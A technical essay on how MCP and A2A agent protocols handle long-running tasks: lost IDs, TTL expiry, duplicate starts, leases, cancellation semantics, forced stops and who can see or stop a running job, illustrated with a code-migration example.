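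Hefner and Roth intended the split, since they require tasks for any work that has to survive a dropped connection. The split is reasonable if servers create tasks for slow calls and clients accept them. While support for tasks remains as patchy as it was in late 2026, many three-hour calls will fall under the rule meant for short ones.

### Getting the result afterwards

A task that survives a lost connection is only useful if the client can find it again, so the Model Context Protocol guide tells clients to store task IDs durably. The host should save the ID before doing anything else, because if it crashes first, the ID is lost.

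Along with the ID, the host needs to save which server issued it, which user account made the call and which conversation the call belongs to. Otherwise it may fetch a valid result and have nowhere to put it. A user who has only a phone can't use an ID saved only on the laptop's disk, so an application with user accounts should probably keep a copy on its own servers.

Saved IDs need protection too. The Model Context Protocol extension lets a server use task IDs as bearer tokens, so anyone who presents an ID gets access. Chang and McCaffrey also require the server to check the caller's permission on every task request, but a server without logins can check only the ID.

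When the laptop opens at minute 100, the host goes back to polling with `tasks/get`. In earlier drafts of the extension, that call also carried the user's answers to questions. Chang and McCaffrey moved those answers to `tasks/update`, partly because a repeated `tasks/get` could have submitted them twice.

If the server returns error -32602 because it doesn't recognise the ID, the migration may still be running. Calling the tool again could start a second migration on top of the first, so the host should instead tell the user that the migration's status is unknown and check the repositories.

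### A one-hour record of a three-hour job

The most likely cause of that error is an expired TTL. Suppose the server had created the migration task with a `ttlMs` of 3,600,000, which is one hour. The TTL starts when the task is created, so it expires at minute 60, when thirteen repositories are done, the server is working on the fourteenth, and the laptop is still closed.

From then on, the server may mark the task as `failed` and may delete it at any time afterwards. The extension does not require the server to stop the work. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol was more explicit, letting the server delete an expired task "regardless of the task status".

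If the server does both, the user who returns at minute 100 gets error -32602. The migration is on its 23rd repository, and the host can't cancel it because a cancel request needs an ID that the server recognises. The server has orphaned a healthy task, which means the task is still running but no client can reach it. When the migration finishes at minute 180, the server has no record in which to store its report.

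Marking the task as `failed` without deleting it isn't much better. A final state can't change, so the record will still be wrong after all 40 repositories have succeeded. A user who sees "failed" at minute 100 will reasonably start again.

Under the extension's rules, a task can still be running after its TTL has passed. One of the extension's sample messages has a task with a one-minute TTL that was created at 10:30 and was still `working` when the server updated it at 10:40, though the times were probably chosen carelessly.

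The original proposal didn't have this trap. In the Model Context Protocol text of SEP-1686, Bansal and Chang had a period called `keepAlive`, which started when the task ended:

| | Period starts | Who chooses it | Earliest deletion with a one-hour period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, October 2025 | When the task ends | Client asks, server may override | Minute 240 |
| MCP 2025-11-25 | When the server creates the task | Client asks, server may override | Minute 60 |
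| Extension, July 2026 | When the server creates the task | Server | Minute 60 |

One advantage of counting the TTL from creation is that every record eventually expires. Under the proposal, the record of a task that hangs forever would never expire, because the task never ends. But a TTL from creation limits the wrong thing, because it applies only to the hung job's database row and not to the job's use of a machine.

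The extension also removed the parameter that let a client ask for a longer period. The client can read `ttlMs` in the first reply and warn the user that the record may be gone by ten o'clock, but it can't prevent that.

The server may change `ttlMs`, which sets how long a task is kept, while the task runs. A sensible server would keep extending this period until the work ends, then leave the result available for at least a day. It would also stop any job whose record it was about to delete. Developers who use the C# SDK have to write this themselves, since the Model Context Protocol documentation lists TTL-based cleanup among the reasons to replace the built-in store. A2A tasks have no TTL field, so a client can't learn from the task how long the agent will keep it.

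### When the first reply gets lost

A client can also lose a task at the start. Suppose the user's application sends the migration call at minute 0. The server creates task A and starts work, but the reply with A's ID gets lost. After a minute the client gives up and calls the tool again, and the server creates task B.

Two migrations are now working through the same 40 repositories, one a minute behind the other. Each repository takes 4.5 minutes, so both migrations are changing the same repository for 3.5 of every 4.5 minutes. The application has only B's ID, so it displays one healthy migration.

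At minute 100 the user notices the mistake and cancels B, and the application confirms the cancellation. Even if the server stops B at once, A carries on, and by minute 180 it has put the mistake into all 40 repositories.

Because a server must store a task before replying, this outcome is possible whenever a reply is lost. The rule solves a different problem, but it guarantees a period when the task exists and the client doesn't have its ID. The extension has no specific rule for a connection that breaks during this period. If the server detects the break before sending the reply, it can treat the call as cancelled and discard the task. After sending the reply, it can reasonably treat the call as successful.

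The client-made IDs in SEP-1686 could have prevented this. The second call would have carried A's ID, so a server that checked for duplicates would have refused to start B, and the client could have polled A. Bansal and Chang considered this the main benefit of their design and expected the extra work for servers to be minor.

With server-made IDs, the client can't ask about A, and the new extension has no list of tasks in which to look for it.

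In A2A, the server also creates the task IDs, but the client puts its own ID on every message, such as `msg-1` in the earlier example. An agent may use that ID to recognise a message it has already received. If it does, and replies to the repeated message with the existing task, the client gets A's ID on the second attempt and no duplicate starts. The check is optional, so a client can't rely on it unless it knows that the agent checks for repeats.

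An A2A client that has lost a reply can use `ListTasks` to look for the task before it tries again. `ListTasks` can filter by state and last update time, so the client can ask for working tasks updated since minute 0. The most recently updated tasks come first. This mostly works, but a delayed first message could still arrive just after the client has checked.

MCP developers can build a similar defence into the tool. The migration tool could accept a `request_key` argument and refuse to start a second job with the same key. This works if the host repeats the call exactly, but a model that writes a new call may also write a new key. It is safer for the server to check instead whether the same user already has a migration running on these repositories and, if so, return that job's details. Any tool that pays invoices should have a check like this, whatever protocol it uses.

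### Work that continues only while someone renews it

A lease is a compromise between stopping at once and carrying on indefinitely. Gray and Cheriton introduced the idea in *Leases* (1989), a paper about computers that keep local copies of shared files. The server gives a computer certain rights over a file for a fixed term, and the computer has to renew the lease to keep them. If the computer crashes, others can wait for the term to end without working out what happened to it. Shorter terms reduce that wait but require more renewals.

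For the migration, the server could work under a 15-minute lease that the host renews each time it polls. If the host polls every minute, a network fault would stop the job only if 15 renewals in a row failed. When the laptop closes at minute 40, the lease runs out at about minute 55. The server pauses after it finishes the thirteenth repository at minute 58.5, so that it doesn't leave that repository half changed.

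Leases work best for orphaned tasks. Nobody holds task A's ID, so nobody renews its lease. The lease would run out at minute 15, and A would stop after four repositories instead of 40. This would happen even if the server never detected the lost reply and the user never knew that A existed.

Leases are less good at handling a user who leaves on purpose. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, an expired lease usually caused a short delay. When a lease controls a tool operation, its expiry halts a job the user may have wanted to run overnight. A lease long enough to last until morning would protect the job, but it would also let a mistaken migration finish. Renewals are also weak evidence that a person is paying attention, since a host on a company's servers could renew all night with nobody watching.

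MCP has no leases, but a server could build one from the existing fields. It could set `ttlMs` to 15 minutes, extend it after every poll and stop the work when the time ran out. It could also pause the work by using the `input_required` state and asking whether to continue. However, a poll might not reach the server, because Chang and McCaffrey made `tasks/get` a pure read so that any system between client and server could answer it from a stored copy. If a cache did that, the server would not extend the lease, even though the host had received a normal response. A separate renewal request would be safer, and it would also signal to the client that there was a lease to renew.

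### Minute 40 under each rule

This table assumes that the server notices the disconnect immediately and that the user restarts or resumes any stopped work at minute 100:

| Rule | What the server does after minute 40 | Finished repositories at minute 100 | End of the job if the instructions were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCP call, July 2026 | Stops as soon as practical | 8, and perhaps part of a ninth | Minute 244 if the tool skips finished repositories, minute 280 if it doesn't |
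| Ordinary MCP call, November 2025 | Carries on | 22 | Minute 180, but the result is lost unless the server supports resumption |
| MCP or A2A task | Carries on | 22 | Minute 180 |
| MCP task with a one-hour TTL | Carries on, but may delete the record from minute 60 | 22 | Minute 180, but the result may be lost |
| 15-minute lease, then a pause | Carries on until minute 58.5 | 13 | Minute 221.5 |

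Whether it is better to stop or carry on depends on how likely a mistake is and how hard it is to undo. Suppose the chance of a mistake is *p*, and repairing one wrong repository takes *c* minutes. If there is a mistake, carrying on means repairing 14 more repositories. If there isn't, stopping delays the job by 64 minutes, even with a tool that skips finished work. If a minute of repair is as bad as a minute of delay, stopping is better when *p* is greater than 64/(64 + 14*c*).

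If a repair takes five minutes, stopping makes sense only when the chance of a mistake is above 48%. If it takes half an hour, the threshold drops to 13%. A minute of somebody's repair work is probably worse than a minute of waiting, which would lower both thresholds, but carrying on still looks right for code that is easy to restore. For a tool that pays invoices, even a small chance of a mistake could justify stopping, because a wrong payment may be impossible to recover.

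The best rule varies from tool to tool. A tool's developer usually knows how hard its changes are to undo, and the user knows whether they are closing the laptop because they are happy with the job or because they have to leave. MCP gives neither of them a standard way to specify what should happen if the connection drops. Until it does, a developer whose tool can do lasting damage should return a task and have the job pause itself when nobody has checked on it for a while.

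## What a cancel request promises

When the user presses stop at minute 100, 22 repositories contain the mistake, and the user wants the server to leave the other 18 unchanged. Neither MCP nor A2A guarantees that it will. A cancel request is only a message, and the rules differ on what the server must do when it receives one and what the user can find out afterwards.

### Five rules for cancelling

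| Rule | What the server must do | What the caller learns | Must the work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP's cancellation notification, for ordinary requests | Cope with notices that arrive too late | Nothing, since a notification gets no reply | No, but the server should stop if it can |
| Proposal SEP-1686, October 2025 | Nothing strictly, but it should set the task to `cancelled` | Nothing until the client polls | No, but the server should stop as fast as it can |
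| `tasks/cancel`, MCP 2025-11-25 | Set the task to `cancelled` before replying, or return an error if the task has ended | The new status, at once | No, but the server should try |
| `tasks/cancel`, 2026 extension | Acknowledge the request | That the server received the request | No |
| A2A's `CancelTask` | Try to cancel, then return the task or an error | The task's state after the attempt | No, the attempt may fail |

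The notification is the oldest of these. It contains the ID of the request to cancel and, optionally, a reason. Since July 2026, clients have sent it only on stdio, because over HTTP they cancel by closing the response stream. The Model Context Protocol lets the server ignore the notification if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it, or can't cancel that kind of work. The client gets no reply either way. If the server finishes the migration and sends its report anyway, the client should ignore the report, so the user may never learn that all 40 repositories changed.

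Bansal and Chang reused the cancellation notification for tasks in SEP-1686. Because the receiver doesn't confirm it, they advised clients to keep polling until the status became `cancelled`, and to assume the cancel had failed if that didn't happen within a reasonable time. The notification contained the original request's ID, not the task's, so a host that might restart had to save both.

An A2A agent tries to cancel the task and then returns it, though it may still be in the working state. If the task has already ended, the agent returns an error. The A2A Protocol specification gives repeated cancels the same effect as a single one, but it also lists cancelled tasks among those that a client can't cancel. If the first reply gets lost and the client tries again, it may therefore receive an error because the first attempt worked. The client should call `GetTask` before telling the user that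 the cancel failed. According to Google Cloud's *Method* page for cancelling A2A tasks, a client should expect no further updates after a cancel if the agent supports cancelling, so a lack of updates doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

### An early "cancelled" or a bare acknowledgement

The two versions of `tasks/cancel` make opposite tradeoffs. In the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, the server had to change the status to `cancelled` before it replied, and the status had to stay that way even if the work ran to completion. The user would see "cancelled" at minute 100. If the migration code never checked for the cancel, all 40 repositories would contain the mistake by minute 180, and the record would still show `cancelled`. The protocol's cancellation page from that year described the reply as the final task state, although the work might still be running.

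Under the 2026 extension, the server replies to a cancel request with an empty result. The task's status may stay at `working` for a while, and the task may still end as `completed`. Under the Model Context Protocol text, the server decides "whether and when" to honour the request and has no obligation to stop.

Chang and McCaffrey justify the change by how servers work. The program that receives the cancel request is often not the one doing the job. A separate worker may pick up the request later, so a status sent back immediately would usually repeat what the next `tasks/get` would show, and the server would have to look up the task to include it. They prefer to treat the request as a signal and have clients get status only from `tasks/get`. An empty reply also gives a client less reason to mistake receipt of the request for the end of the work.

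These are good reasons for an empty reply, but they don't explain why the server no longer has to try to stop the work. Under the 2025 version, servers were supposed to try, as A2A agents are. Under the extension, a server can discard every cancel request and still comply fully. Some work can't be stopped, such as a payment that a bank has already accepted, so servers couldn't always meet a strict duty to stop. They could still meet a requirement to try, or to admit that the tool can't be stopped.

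In the 2025 version, a server declared whether it supported `tasks/cancel`, so a host could hide the stop button when the server didn't. The extension also dropped this declaration. Every server with tasks must now accept the request, even if it has no way to act on it, so a host can't determine in advance which servers can cancel a task.

Even so, the extension can give the user better information. Here is what a client would see in three cases, assuming that it keeps polling and that the server updates the status only when the work actually ends (if the rules allow it):

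| What happened | MCP 2025-11-25 | 2026 extension |
|---|---|---|
| The worker stopped after repository 23 | `cancelled` at once | `working`, then `cancelled` |
| The worker carried on to repository 40 | `cancelled` at once, and permanently | `working`, then `completed` with the report |
| The job ended just before the request arrived | Error -32602 | `completed` with the report |

Under the 2025 rule, the first two cases look identical, although one leaves 23 repositories to repair and the other leaves 40. The extension can distinguish them. A user who sees the early "cancelled" can conclude only that the server accepted the request. The bare acknowledgement supports the same conclusion and is less likely to suggest a stronger one.

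Both assumptions can easily fail. The extension lets a client stop polling and delete everything it holds about a task as soon as it has sent the cancel. A host that does this loses the task ID, so if the server ignores the cancel, the migration keeps running as an orphaned task while the user believes it has stopped.

The second assumption fails in the official C# SDK. According to its Model Context Protocol documentation, the built-in code marks the task as `cancelled` before it signals the tool. A server built this way complies with the 2026 rule but gives users the same result as the 2025 rule. The SDK also requires the store to ignore any change to a task that has ended. This prevents a late cancel from overwriting a finished report, but it also makes the store discard the report of a tool that finishes after the cancel.

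A server would do better to leave the status at `working`, set the message to "Stopping after repository 23", and switch to `cancelled` once the worker has exited. The host should show "Stop requested" until then. Before cancelling, the host should fetch the task once, because a cancelled task in the extension has no field for a result. The server can list the changed repositories in the status message, but it isn't required to. Under the 2025 version, the server could even delete the record immediately after the cancel.

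### What happens inside the server

Suppose the server does want to stop. Usually it still can't just switch off the migration code, because most servers use cooperative cancellation, in which the running program has to check whether anyone has asked it to stop. With the official Ruby SDK, the loop might look like this:

```ruby
repositories.each do |repo|
  break if server_context.cancelled?
  migrate(repo)
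end
```

The `cancelled?` call only reads a flag that the SDK sets when a cancel request arrives. According to its Model Context Protocol documentation, the SDK never ends a tool's code by force. A tool can also call `raise_if_cancelled!`, which exits the loop by raising an error. If the tool's code doesn't take the `server_context` object, it can't check the flag and runs to the end. The C# SDK's cancellation token works similarly.

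How much damage the migration does after minute 100 depends on where the developer put the check. At that moment the server is one minute into repository 23:

| The worker checks | It stops at | Repositories finished after the cancel | Repositories with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every repository | Minute 103.5 | 1 | 23 |
| After every ten | Minute 135 | 8 | 30 |
| Never | Minute 180 | 18 | 40 |

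If a worker checks after every *k* repositories and the cancel arrives at a random moment, it will finish an average of (*k* + 1)/2 more repositories before stopping. That is one repository when *k* is 1, and five and a half when *k* is 10. The average wait is 2.25*k* minutes, so a worker that checks after every ten repositories takes an average of 22.5 minutes to stop.

The developer has no good reason to check for cancellation so rarely here. Reading a flag takes almost no time, and even a database query is negligible next to the four and a half minutes each repository takes. The tool could also check several times within each repository. If it works on a separate copy of each repository and publishes the copy only when that repository is finished, it can abandon repository 23 at minute 100 and leave just 22 to repair. Each check should come at a point where stopping does no harm, which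 rules out checking halfway through writing a file.

A job can do most of its work after a system has responded to a request to cancel it. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents' work across different machines, includes a small test of this using a simple artificial job. Each job had twelve stages, and each stage waited 200 milliseconds and then wrote a record. The cancel went out after the third record. Every job that checked for a cancel before writing stopped at stage three, while those that didn't check finished all twelve stages and wrote eight or nine of their records after the system had responded to the cancel. The test didn't measure the overhead of the checks when nobody cancels.

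A tool that is blocked on a slow request can't check its cancellation flag until the request returns. The Ruby SDK partly solves this for older connections on which a tool can send the client a question and wait for the answer. Over HTTP, cancelling the tool call also interrupts the wait. Over stdio, the server's only thread is blocked waiting for input, so the tool can't react to the cancellation until the answer arrives.

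### Cancels that don't reach the work

The best evidence on how real software handles cancellation comes from *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), which tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Khan wrote minimal test programs that ran without a model, to isolate what each framework does when someone cancels. In at least one setup for each framework, a tool made its change after the caller had seen the cancel take effect.

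Most of these failures involved tools on worker threads, which programs use to run slow jobs separately. The framework stopped waiting for the thread, but the thread kept running. Khan also tested asynchronous tools, which Python can interrupt while they wait, in three Python frameworks, and they stopped cleanly. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even asynchronous tools kept running. Two tools that look the same to the user can therefore respond differently to the same stop button because of a choice the developer made for other reasons.

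Moving to a more robust system doesn't automatically help. Khan ran the same kind of test on Temporal, the workflow software that Davis's company makes. A job that regularly reported back received the cancel and made no change. An identical job that didn't report back made its change after the caller had seen the cancel. Temporal can deliver a cancel to a running job only through these reports. It documents this, but a developer still has to know about it.

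Khan built these programs to test whether failures were possible, so they don't show how often a cancel fails in ordinary use. Each failure involved a single change that was already under way, which is less serious than a loop that keeps running for 80 minutes after the cancel. Khan does cite 13 public incidents, some of which are cancellation failures.

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) analyses 833 fault reports from a search of 473 code repositories. One of its 27 fault types covers cancel requests that don't get through and stop requests that the running code ignores. The paper's example is a report that calling `stream.stop()` in LangGraph's JavaScript version failed to stop the stream. In a survey of 55 MCP server developers, 29% (about 16) had encountered this type of fault. Of those who rated its severity, 56%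 called it major or critical.

The paper's headline survey claim, that developers had met 20 of the 27 types on average, doesn't fit its own table, which implies about 12. The repository data was collected in September 2025, before MCP had tasks, so the fault reports can't show how well `tasks/cancel` works. Public reports probably also understate the problem, because people see an error and report it when a tool crashes, but may not find out for days, if at all, that a tool kept running after a cancel.

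*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a separate study of 407 issues from 279 server repositories, found that faults in settings and configuration were the most common, so cancellation is probably not the most common weakness in MCP servers. But while a configuration fault usually keeps a tool from working, a cancellation fault leaves the user unable to stop a tool that is already running.

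### Changes already made

Even if a cancel at minute 100 works perfectly, 22 repositories still have the mistake. None of the five rules requires the server to undo anything, which seems right, because a protocol can't specify how to reverse the effects of an arbitrary tool.

Undoing changes before the worker has stopped can make things worse. Suppose the host sees `cancelled` at minute 100 and immediately asks an agent to restore the 22 finished repositories. At minute 103.5 the worker finishes repository 23, which isn't on the agent's list. If the agent instead includes repository 23 and restores it at minute 102, the worker then writes its changes over the restored code. In both cases the user ends up with one bad repository and a report that everything is clean.

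*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a more general form of this problem, which it calls orphaned compensation, where a program tries to reverse an action without knowing whether the action happened. If a payment tool loses its connection and the agent issues a refund to be safe, the company may refund money that it never took. The program should first find out what happened. A refund tool can look up the original payment itself and refund it only if it exists. For the migration, the server should confirm that the worker has exited, list the repositories that changed and only then start restoring them. This is another reason not to report `cancelled` before the work has stopped.

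### Work that the server started elsewhere

Now suppose that after migrating each repository, the migration server has a separate build system run the company's tests, which take an hour. Repository 9 finished migrating at minute 40.5, so when the host cancels the migration task at minute 100, the tests for repositories 9 to 22 are still running. The worker stops at minute 103.5, and the server correctly reports `cancelled`. The build system isn't notified, so it keeps testing code that nobody wants. If it also publishes code that passes, the mistake could reach customers after the cancel.

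MCP has no way to express the relationship between parent and child tasks, which Bansal and Chang left to future work. They sketched a deployment task that lists a build and a test run as its children, each with its own ID, so that a client could follow the whole tree. Their sketch didn't cover what cancelling the parent should do to the children, and the 2026 extension has no fields for linking parent and child tasks or for specifying how cancelling a parent affects its children.

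A2A can group related tasks under one context ID, but `CancelTask` accepts a single task ID. A client can list the tasks in a context and cancel them one by one, but only those on the agent it is calling. If that agent has passed work to another agent, the client may have no record of the second agent, because A2A is designed to hide how an agent does its job.

So the server's developer has to handle it. The server should store the ID of every job it starts. When a cancel request arrives, it should stop starting new jobs before it cancels the existing ones. Otherwise, a new test run could start just after the server had finished cancelling the old ones. The build system may also treat cancel requests as cooperative, in which case the server should wait for each job to end before it reports `cancelled`.

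Sometimes the problem is bad information that has already spread, so there is no job to cancel. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested a smart-home system in which one agent supplied a device schedule with a corrupted entry and an assistant used it to control a lamp. When nobody intervened after a late alert, about 13 wrong lamp commands went through in each run. Blocking the schedule at its source made no difference because the assistant already had it in memory. Stopping the whole team of agents prevented the wrong commands but also shut down the assistant. The paper's own system traces which agents have used the bad data and blocks only the actions that depend on it. Neither MCP nor A2A gives a client the records it would need to do that.

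### Stops that don't rely on cooperation

If the server ignores a cancel, the user or the company has other options. They stop the migration more reliably, but they have their own costs:

| Method | Repositories finished with the mistake | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| End the process at minute 100 | 22 | Repository 23 may be half changed |
| Withdraw the server's access to the code at minute 100 | 22 | Other jobs that use the same access fail too |
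| Let a 15-minute credential expire, last renewed at minute 100 | 25 | The server can keep working until minute 115 |
| Limit every job to one hour | 13 | Correct migrations stop as well |

The most direct way to stop an operation is to end its process. The agent system in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) does this when a subtask goes wrong, for example by repeating the same error, then marks the subtask as cancelled and lets later steps go ahead. The subtask's code doesn't need to check a flag, but it also has no chance to clean up. Later steps have to handle a cancellation notice where they expected a result. A host can end an MCP server the same way if it runs over stdio, but only the operator can end a remote server.

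If the company controls the code host, it can withdraw the migration's credentials without help from the server's operator. The migration can't change a repository it can no longer log in to. But *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that cancelling a credential doesn't affect actions that another system has already accepted, or jobs that those actions triggered. For example, the build system would keep running its tests. Credentials that expire unless renewed limit a runaway job in the same way as the leases described earlier.

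Time limits set in advance also protect a user who isn't watching, but only if something enforces them. Khan found that timeouts can fail much as cancels do. In LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework, a tool could make its change after the caller had received a timeout. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, and the change still went through. OpenAI's Agents SDK doesn't allow its built-in timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, which is less convenient but avoids promising a limit it can't enforce. For the migration, a limit on the number of changes may work better than a limit on time. If the code host had required fresh approval after every ten repositories, the mistake would have reached only ten.

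Khan's solution, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve every change before it happens. After a cancel, it refuses further changes from that run, whatever the tool's code is doing. In Khan's tests, it blocked every failure found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. The guarantee holds only if every change goes through SoundGate. A tool that can reach the code host another way, such as with a password saved on the server, can bypass it.

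### The stop button in the EU AI Act

European law requires more of some systems than these protocols do. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, this includes a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems are mainly those for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products. The rule would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, whether or not it used MCP, but would not normally cover a code migration tool.

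Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring. The date that binds a provider therefore depends on whether, and in what form, the amendment was adopted.

A stop button that only sends `tasks/cancel` would be a weak way to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because an MCP server can acknowledge the request and keep working. The Act doesn't mention MCP, and it may not always be clear whether a remote tool counts as part of the AI system. But a provider that relies on one would be wise to test that it stops when asked, or to have a way to cut off its access.

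Relying only on force may also fail to leave a "safe state", since killing the migration at minute 100 could leave repository 23 half changed. A cooperative cancel leaves every repository whole, but only if the worker acts on the request. The company should therefore request a cooperative cancel first and use force if the worker doesn't stop. A worker that checks for a cancel after every repository will stop within four and a half minutes, so if the migration is still running five minutes after the request, the company should withdraw the migration's access to the code.

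## What people can see and answer while the work runs

Anyone who wants to stop the migration needs its task ID, because MCP requires the ID for every request about the task. The user who started the migration has the ID saved in their application. But suppose that user is on a flight at minute 100 when a supervisor notices the mistake in the instructions. The supervisor has never had the ID, so they would have to find the task before they could stop it.

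### Finding a job that someone else started

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol had an optional request, `tasks/list`, that returned the caller's tasks a page at a time. Any task a client could look up by ID also had to appear in that client's list. The 2026 extension has no such request.

Chang and McCaffrey removed task listing because, once MCP had dropped sessions, a server without user accounts had no way to match tasks to clients. It can recognise a task ID when a client presents one, but it can't determine whether two IDs belong to the same client, so any list would have to show every client all the tasks.

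The argument is sound for servers without logins, but under the 2025 version, servers that couldn't identify callers were already not supposed to offer the list. Removing the request also stopped servers with logins from offering the list, which they could have kept doing safely.

A2A kept its equivalent, `ListTasks`. The A2A Protocol specification tells agents to authenticate every request under the scheme they publish, so an agent can normally identify the caller, and it must return only the tasks the caller is allowed to see. The caller can filter tasks by state, update time or context, and can ask for each task's outputs so far. A page holds 50 tasks by default and 100 at most.

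The supervisor could use `ListTasks` to find the migration and then cancel it, if the agent lets one employee see another's tasks. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that A2A requires access checks but lets each agent set the rules. The supervisor would get an empty list if the agent ties tasks to user accounts, or a list of the migration and everyone else's tasks if it ties them to the company.

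MCP's old list had the same limit, because it covered only tasks from the caller's own authorization context (usually their login). Removing the list therefore made little difference to this supervisor, who has to get the ID from the user's application or ask whoever runs the server.

Even with full access, a supervisor can miss unfinished work when using `ListTasks`. The state filter takes one state at a time, so finding all unfinished work takes four requests: submitted, working, input required and auth required. The time filter leaves out stalled jobs. If the migration hung at minute 36, a search at minute 100 for tasks updated in the last half hour won't find it. Without the filter, it will be near the end of the list, because the most recently updated tasks come first. A supervisor looking for stalled jobs should fetch every page and start with the oldest update. The list also covers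 only one agent, so a company that uses several has to query each one separately.

### The task ID as a key

Suppose the user sends the supervisor the task ID in a chat message. If the server checks only the ID, the supervisor and anyone else who sees the message can read the task, follow its updates, answer its requests for input and cancel it.

Guessing an ID is not the main danger. A version 4 UUID, a common kind of random ID, has 122 random bits. If a server held a million tasks and an attacker tried a million IDs a second, finding one would take more than 10^17 years on average. But the extension specifies only "sufficient entropy", without a number, and Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) points out that an ID built largely from the time of day could arguably qualify.

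Task IDs are more likely to leak. Mindgard, a security company, expects them to turn up in logs, support tickets and pasted error reports. The HTTP header that carries the ID for load balancers adds to the risk, because any proxy that can read the header can also log it.

The versions differ on what else a server must check:

| Version | Who may use a task | If the server can't identify callers |
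|---|---|---|
| MCP 2025-11-25 | Only callers from the same authorization context | IDs must be hard to guess, and the server should document the risk |
| Proposal SEP-2663 | Only callers who pass a permission check on every request | The ID is the only protection |
| Published 2026 extension | No rule | IDs must be hard to guess |
| A2A 1.0 | Only callers whom the agent's own rules allow | A2A expects the agent to identify them |

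The third row is probably a mistake. SEP-2663 lists four security points, and Mindgard found that the published text repeats three of them word for word and leaves out the permission check. The proposal now has a notice saying that it is a historical record and that the current specification is authoritative, so the missing rule is no longer binding. The maintainers' test suite marks both this rule and the one on hard-to-guess IDs as impossible to test by looking at messages. The ID rule still made it into the extension, which is why Mindgard suspects an oversight. Mindgard reported the
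omission to the maintainers on 30 July, according to its *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026).

Under MCP's general authorization rules, servers must not return data to unauthorized parties. Mindgard reads this as covering only whether a login token was meant for that server. A broader reading is possible, but a developer could easily miss it. The November 2026 version of the official Model Context Protocol guide lists six steps for server developers to support tasks, but checking who is asking is not one of them.

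A developer can avoid revealing whether a task exists by returning the "not found" error both when the task doesn't exist and when it belongs to someone else. Mindgard and A2A both recommend this. Mindgard therefore overstates the problem when it argues, a few paragraphs before its recommendation, that even a careful developer can't avoid the leak because the extension has no error for a task that belongs to someone else. AGNTCY notes that an A2A agent must check access before it runs any lookup that might reveal whether the task exists.

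Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for one of its A2A services, requires an OAuth scope (a broad permission attached to a login) to read a task. The scope covers a whole service, so the service needs a further check to stop one user from reading another's tasks.

The extension also doesn't tie a task's lifetime to the login that created it. Suppose the user leaves the company at minute 50 and their account is closed. The migration may continue, and if the server checks only task IDs, the copy of the ID on the former employee's laptop still works. Developers should check the caller's account on every task request and decide in advance what happens to running jobs when an account closes. The maintainers still have time to restore the rule, since the Model Context Protocol's tasks working group aims to resolve gaps in the tests and the life cycle before tasks return to the core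 protocol.

### What a watcher learns

Suppose the supervisor has the ID and permission to use it. At minute 100, `tasks/get` returns the state `working`, some timestamps and possibly a status message such as "Updating repository 23 of 40". Tasks in the Model Context Protocol extension can't carry log messages or the progress notifications that open requests have, so the status message is the main account of the work, but the server's developer may not have provided one.

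A status message is free text. A host can display it but can't reliably turn it into a progress bar, because one server may write "23 of 40" and another "nearly there". Each message also replaces the previous one. Suppose repository 5 fails its tests at minute 20 and the server shows this message for 30 seconds. A host that polls once a minute has an even chance of missing it, and the supervisor who looks at minute 100 won't see it. The server should repeat anything that still matters in each new message, as in "22 of 40 done, tests failing in repository 5, now updating repository 23".

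An A2A agent can give watchers more by adding a short report to the task's artifacts after each repository. A supervisor who subscribes at minute 100 first receives the task as it stands, which can include all 22 reports. The user, the supervisor and a team dashboard can each have their own stream, and closing one doesn't affect the others. The A2A Protocol specification gives the example of team members monitoring the same long job.

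A2A tasks can also include a message history, but the agent decides which messages to keep. The specification warns against relying on messages for critical information, since a client that disconnects may never receive some of them. The agent should therefore use an artifact to report the failure in repository 5.

Several MCP clients can also follow one task if they have its ID and the server allows it, because polling doesn't change anything. A client that subscribes to updates can miss some. In the Python SDK, according to Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions*, a dropped stream raises an error and the server doesn't replay what the client missed. For a task, the client can fetch the current state to recover everything except status messages that were replaced while it was disconnected.

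A2A deliberately hides an agent's inner workings, and MCP doesn't require a server to reveal its own. The supervisor knows that repository 23 is in progress only because the server reported it, and can't see what the server will do next. In a code migration, the supervisor can check the server's reports independently against the repositories' change history, but other tools may leave no such record.

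The application determines what the user sees while a task runs. Chang and McCaffrey point out that client code can do all the polling in the background and return only the final result. If the developer adds nothing more, the user sees only a spinner for three hours and none of the 40 status messages the server writes.

The model may not have the task's status either. If the user types "how far has it got?", the model can answer only if the host has passed the status on. The 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol let a server supply a sentence for the model to read as soon as a task began, so that the model could carry on with other work. The extension omits this, so the host has to write the sentence itself.

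### An approval for repository 10

Suppose repository 10 contains the company's payment code, and the server needs approval before changing it. It finishes repository 9 at minute 40.5, half a minute after the user closed the laptop. It sets the task to `input_required` and stops. At minute 100 the user opens the laptop, and the host's next check returns this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 47,
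  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "taskId": "b7c1f0d4-52e9-4a6b-9d3e-81f6a2c05e77",
    "status": "input_required",
    "statusMessage": "9 of 40 done, waiting for approval",
    "createdAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T09:40:30Z",
    "ttlMs": 86400000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 60000,
    "inputRequests": {
      "approve-repo-10": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
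        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
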